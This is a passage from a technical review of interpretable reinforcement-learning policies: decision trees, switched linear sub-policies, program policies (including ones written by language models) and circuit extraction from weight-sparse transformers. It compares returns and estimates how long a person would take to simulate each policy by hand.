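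They measured conversion loss as the drop in return from the trained model to the readable one, divided by the typical spread of the returns. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. The loss was 3.4 for trees of depth five copied from a network, 2.5 for copied trees of depth eight and 3.1 for converted soft trees. For SYMPOL it was about zero, as it should be, since the trained tree and the readable tree are the same. The returns show how much this helped:

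| Task | Full network | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |

Direct training was far better than copying on Pendulum and clearly better on LunarLander, but made little difference on Acrobot and MountainCar. Even without conversion loss, the small LunarLander tree scored almost 300 points below the full network, probably in part because each of its tests used only one input. Dey and colleagues' single LunarLander network scored 247 with only eight neurons, and Kohler and colleagues also found that a small network suited this task best.

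SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning, compared with 60 for the copied trees of depth five and 292 for those of depth eight. Vos and Verwer had trouble interpreting even a 29-node tree, but some of SYMPOL's trees were much smaller than average. One of these small trees revealed a flaw in a policy for a grid world where the agent must get past lava to a goal in the top right corner. The tree followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava, but never checked for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. They retrained the agent with random positions, and the new tree checked for the goal.

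### Policies made of a few linear parts

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf suits cart-pole better than a robot with six motors. An alternative is to switch between several linear policies. Ordinary ReLU networks already do this, because each combination of active neurons amounts to one linear formula, but they have a huge number of formulas. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) found that even a small network applied a different formula at about 950 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

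Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator limits a policy to a chosen number of linear sub-policies. At each step, a neural network selects one sub-policy, which alone determines the action. On the DeepMind Control tasks, the average normalised score was 0.81 with 8 sub-policies and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network. With 8, the policy came within 3% of the ordinary network on 57% of the tasks. In navigation tests, policies with 64 sub-policies did well in all the mazes, but those with 8 often failed in the more difficult ones.

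The list of active sub-policies can reveal structure in the behaviour. When a simulated cheetah ran, the same few sub-policies repeated in a cycle that matched its stride. In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between one pair of sub-policies to walk straight and another pair to turn.

Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the selector is not interpretable. A person can follow how the chosen sub-policy calculates the action, but not why the selector chose it. The selector has three layers of 1,024 neurons, which comes to about 2.1 million parameters for the cheetah's 17 inputs. At ten seconds per parameter, a person would need about three working years to find out which sub-policy applies, and then 18 minutes to calculate the action. The ordinary HalfCheetah network takes 200 hours, so the whole policy is much harder to simulate.

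*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) makes the selector linear as well. At each step, the selector scores each of eight linear experts, and the one with the highest score controls the robot. The table compares SMOSE's returns with those of two ordinary networks, the smaller of which has about as many parameters as SMOSE uses for a single action.

| Task | Usual network | Small network | SMOSE |
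|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,810 | 7,214 | 7,310 |
| Walker2d | 4,358 | 2,967 | 4,224 |
| Hopper | 2,636 | 3,076 | 2,816 |
| Ant | 5,255 | 4,163 | 3,245 |
| Reacher | −3.75 | −4.82 | −5.49 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 59 | 45 |

SMOSE outperformed earlier interpretable methods on five of the six tasks, and it nearly matched the usual network on Walker2d. But the small ordinary network had a higher return than SMOSE on four tasks, so the results don't show that switching between linear parts is generally a better use of a few hundred parameters. The argument for SMOSE therefore depends on it being easier to understand.

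Vincze and colleagues count 360 active parameters for HalfCheetah and 1,872 in total. These figures evidently include the outputs that vary the actions during training, which a person can ignore. Without them, the selector has 144 numbers and each expert has 108. A person would use 252 numbers to compute one action, which takes 42 minutes, and would have 1,008 to read in total. The network with 8 neurons per layer takes about as long to simulate but has only 270 numbers to read.

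Readable parts also don't guarantee a clear explanation. Vincze and colleagues examined all eight experts for the Reacher arm after dropping the smaller weights. Some experts steer the fingertip towards the target, while others seem to push it away. They suggest that one of the latter "likely builds momentum" for another expert to use. That may be correct, but it is a guess about how the experts work together that can't be confirmed from the weights alone.

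### Policies written as programs

A program can combine conditions, formulas and existing procedures. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, used one to schedule factory jobs, each of which has to visit several machines in a fixed order. The goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules of thumb for this, such as doing the shortest task first. Hu and colleagues' system, ProRL, learns a program that chooses among five such rules:

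- If one weighted sum is positive, favour the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if another weighted sum is positive, favour the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, do the shortest task first.

Each sum uses five named quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. The two sums contain 12 numbers in total, which a person could work through in about two minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the five quantities and apply the chosen rule. However, most participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment could not reliably calculate a weighted sum of that length.

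ProRL finds such programs without gradients. It randomly changes the best program so far, tunes the numbers in each new version using the results of earlier trials, and keeps the best version.

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a program loses by being shallow. For a program of depth $d$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\, c^{\,d}$$

The constants $L_V$ and $L_Q$ describe how quickly the value of a situation changes as its measurements change, and $c$, which is below 1, is the factor by which each test shrinks the region of situations still being considered. The loss limit falls exponentially with depth, but programs also become harder to read, because one of depth $d$ can have up to $2^d - 1$ tests. If each situation has five measurements, halving the region in every direction takes five levels, so $c$ is about 0.87 per level. Reducing the limit to a tenth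 would then take 17 levels, or up to 131,071 tests. Hu and colleagues capped the depth at four because people struggle to understand large programs. The guarantee is weak at that depth, so the case for shallow programs depends on their measured results.

On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.0% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a neural network trained to choose among the same five rules were 7.1% longer, and those from the best single rule were 7.7% longer. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, the figures were 9.1%, 17.0% and 17.7%, although a conventional solver given an hour per problem came within 0.02% of the best known schedules. ProRL also beat the neural network with 100 practice runs to the network's 10,000.

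Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which arrives only when the last job finishes. The network's critic has to estimate how each earlier choice contributed, whereas ProRL only compares finished schedules. This is the clearest case here of a small policy that does better because its training avoids gradients. But both methods trained a new policy for each problem, so a program that works well for one set of jobs may not work for another.

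### Language models as the search method

ProRL changes its programs at random. Since 2025, several systems have used large language models to propose changes instead. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) has a language model write and revise Python programs that play Atari games. It reports scores competitive with deep reinforcement learning after much less training time and far fewer interactions with the game. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) and *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) combine language models with evolutionary search.

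*PolicyEvolve* (2025) does this for games with several players. The language model writes a first program from a description of the game, and the system runs it and sends any error messages back for repair. A program that wins more than 60% of its games against a pool of earlier programs joins the pool. Otherwise, the model gets the three best attempts so far, with an explanation of each, and writes an improved version.

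Having a language model write the policy as a program avoids some of the problems that make small networks hard to train. A program has no random starting weights, so training can't fail because of a bad initialisation. The language model can also rewrite several parts of the program at once, while gradient training has to improve a policy in small steps. In a sense, the language model is the over-parameterised part of the system, as a large critic is when it trains a small actor.

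Choosing good constants for a program remains difficult. A language model can easily propose a cart-pole rule that adds some multiple of the angle to the angular velocity, but it has to guess that the multiple should be about 3. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that such guessing is inefficient and often performs poorly, and adds a numerical search to tune each program's constants. This search is far easier than training a network because a short program has only a few constants. Language models can also have trouble keeping to a restricted programming language, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls a core limitation of one such method.

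The high scores of these programs may come partly from better building blocks, as with the added tests in the Orchard game, rather than from better search by language models. Programs can compare two objects directly, remember earlier events and repeat steps. Language models were also trained on a lot of text about cart-pole and Atari, so they may partly reproduce good strategies from that text instead of discovering them. A better test would compare these programs with a trained network of similar size on a task with unfamiliar rules.

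Language models are much better at writing code than they were in 2025, so the earlier results probably understate what this approach can do. But better models could also write longer programs, and a program with hundreds of interacting lines can be as hard to simulate as a deep tree. Someone who wants a policy that a person can work through would still have to limit the program's length, as Hu and colleagues limited depth, and accept whatever return is possible within that limit.

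## Large models with mostly zero weights

A cap on length or depth shrinks the whole policy, but a reader often wants to understand only one of its behaviours. Another approach keeps the network large and fixes most of its weights at zero, to try to make the part behind each behaviour (its *circuit*) small enough to follow. The pruned controllers described earlier also had mostly zero weights, but researchers measured their returns and didn't look for circuits in them. The best evidence on circuits comes from language models.

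### Setting weights to zero during training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code to predict the next *token* (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. The networks started dense, and the share of zeros rose over the first half of training until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough, so the set of connections can change during training, as it did in the controllers that Tan and colleagues trained.

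Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In their terms, a *node* is a neuron or another single number that one part of the network passes to the next, and an *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They extracted each circuit as follows:

1. Give every node a switch.
2. If a node is off, replace its value with its average over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current input.
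3. Leave the network's weights alone, and train the switches to get the task right with as few nodes as possible.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed target, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted Python code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes sharply reduced performance on the task, so the full network relies on those nodes.

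### Closing a quotation mark

A string in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

- At the opening mark, one neuron gives a positive output for either kind of mark. Another gives a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
- A later layer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The first neuron determines which token it copies from, and the second determines what it copies.
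- At the end of the string, the copied number is therefore positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, which raises the probability of the matching mark.

At ten seconds per weight, a person would need 90 seconds to work through nine edges, plus more time to repeat part of the calculation for every earlier token.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that the circuit would fail on very long lists, which dilute the average, and on text with an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment, which raises it. Both caused errors in the full network, and long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability. As with the Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle, people found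 a flaw by reading a small part of the model.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. To find the bracket circuit, they also needed test cases for that one task. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without such cases.

### Why a larger network can be easier to follow

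In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that they could improve both by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 40,000 connections, an average of 40 per neuron. With 4,000 neurons and the same number of connections, the average is only 10. The wider layer can represent everything the narrower one could, because the extra neurons can go unused. It can also represent separate concepts with separate neurons instead of mixing them in one.

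A larger network need not be harder to read if most of its weights are zero. In the earlier estimates for HalfCheetah, widening a dense network from 32 to 256 neurons per layer multiplied a person's work by 39. In a sparse network, most of the added weights are zeros, which a reader can skip, and the circuit for a given behaviour can shrink as the network grows. The larger network may predict better because it can represent more or because it is easier to train, and these experiments don't separate the two.

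Limiting the number of active neurons has a similar effect on circuits but not on the arithmetic. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small transformers on children's stories. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons of this kind, and only the 8 with the largest outputs stay active for any token. They fitted the prediction error $L$ to the layer's width $M$ and the number of active neurons $K$:

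$$L \propto M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the error, but making the layer about 2.3 times wider cancels out the increase. For 14 of 15 test sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. However, each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. To find out which 8 neurons are active, a person also has to calculate all 8,192, each with 256 inputs. These 2.1 million multiplications per layer would take about three working years.

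### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. For one weight, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

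They tested each description in two ways. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ the error with the weight set to zero everywhere, and $L_f$ the error with the weight working only where the description applies. The first test measures how much of the weight's effect comes back:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The second test, called *inverse*, uses the same formula but keeps the weight only where the description does *not* apply. If removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the description applies lowers the error to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the error only to 2.009, inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of the text. Without the inverse test and the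 limit on coverage, a description that applies almost everywhere would pass easily.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text the description came from | New text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

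The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test got stricter. The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the order of the four models, since using a different language model for the descriptions changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they reach a majority only by counting the zeros. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the descriptions couldn't express, since most descriptions only check for particular tokens and none keep track of earlier text. The tests also show only when a weight matters, and someone simulating the model would also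 need to know what it contributes to the calculation.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task and still work differently from the full network. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on short stories. Sparse networks had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a smaller, less consistent advantage on the third.

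Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the network had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Extraction found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the network had no reason to have learned the task. The normal version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Apparently, switching off the right combination of nodes can create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

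A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During extraction, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full network was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful extractions gave circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences. Someone relying on one of those circuits would have confidently mispredicted the full network's output for most of these sentences.

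Drori blames the extraction method rather than sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori replaced switched-off nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, but with averages, even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. The 16-fold reduction may therefore shrink under a stricter method.

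### What it costs and how far it goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. All 20 tasks are simple choices between two continuations. Circuits for harder behaviour might be too large to read or might have no simple description.

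Even a perfect circuit doesn't make the model simulatable in either of Lipton's senses, because the model's output also depends on all the nonzero weights outside the circuit. A person would need about 2,800 hours of arithmetic per token to simulate a model with a million nonzero weights. The circuit is a shortcut that works for inputs from the task it was found on, and the reader has to know which inputs those are.

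### From language models to controllers

These results may not carry over to controllers, most of which aren't transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers among the open problems in this kind of research. But controllers are usually far smaller than language models, so a large increase in training compute may be practical. Gao and colleagues also suggest saving computation by studying a narrow set of tasks, and a controller for one robot already performs only a narrow set.

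In the closest test, Sheng and Fu (2026, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*) used reinforcement learning to train transformers to choose steps in logical proofs. The networks had about 416 million weights, with 0% to 90% of them set to zero. Some proofs needed one rule and others combined several. In a network with 75% zeros, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. Extracting circuits can therefore identify the parts of a network that matter for a particular skill after reinforcement learning.

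The most important groups of connections in the sparse network's circuits overlapped by 16% with those from a dense network trained on the same problems, about what chance would produce. Reading a sparse policy may therefore reveal little about a dense one that makes the same choices. Each problem also required only one decision, so the network never had to deal with the consequences of an earlier action. Because the main comparison of circuit sizes averages over all levels of sparsity, it doesn't show whether more zeros made the circuits smaller.

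In an experiment closer to ordinary control, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained actors with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to reach a goal in small grid worlds while avoiding moving obstacles. They arranged the neurons on a plane and penalised weights more if they connected distant neurons. As the penalty grew, the network split into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement, with a moderate loss of return. A reader can then study how the agent chooses between left and right without the vertical module, but still needs both modules to predict whether it will move left or up. The strongest penalties also made the networks rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, so the most readable policies may leave out important information.

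Dense controllers may contain small circuits too. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that 0.16% of one agent's parameters were enough for full performance on its memory tasks. Drori's nonsense task is a reason to doubt that such a circuit shows how the agent works. But the researchers also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour and succeeded 90% of the time, which is better evidence than performance alone.

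A controller with few active neurons can also be hard to simulate by hand. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) found that some Pong agents with random, untrained vision layers used only 1 to 3 of the 64 neurons in the next layer. Each of those neurons still combines 3,136 unnamed numbers, a calculation that would take a person almost nine hours.

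Circuit extraction may also be harder to trust in a controller, because it depends on a fixed set of test cases. As in behavioural cloning, a good cart-pole policy's normal episodes would include few states in which the pole is about to fall, so the circuit could leave out nodes that matter only in those states. Researchers would have to include recoveries from bad states in the test cases, then check the circuit by letting it control the cart.
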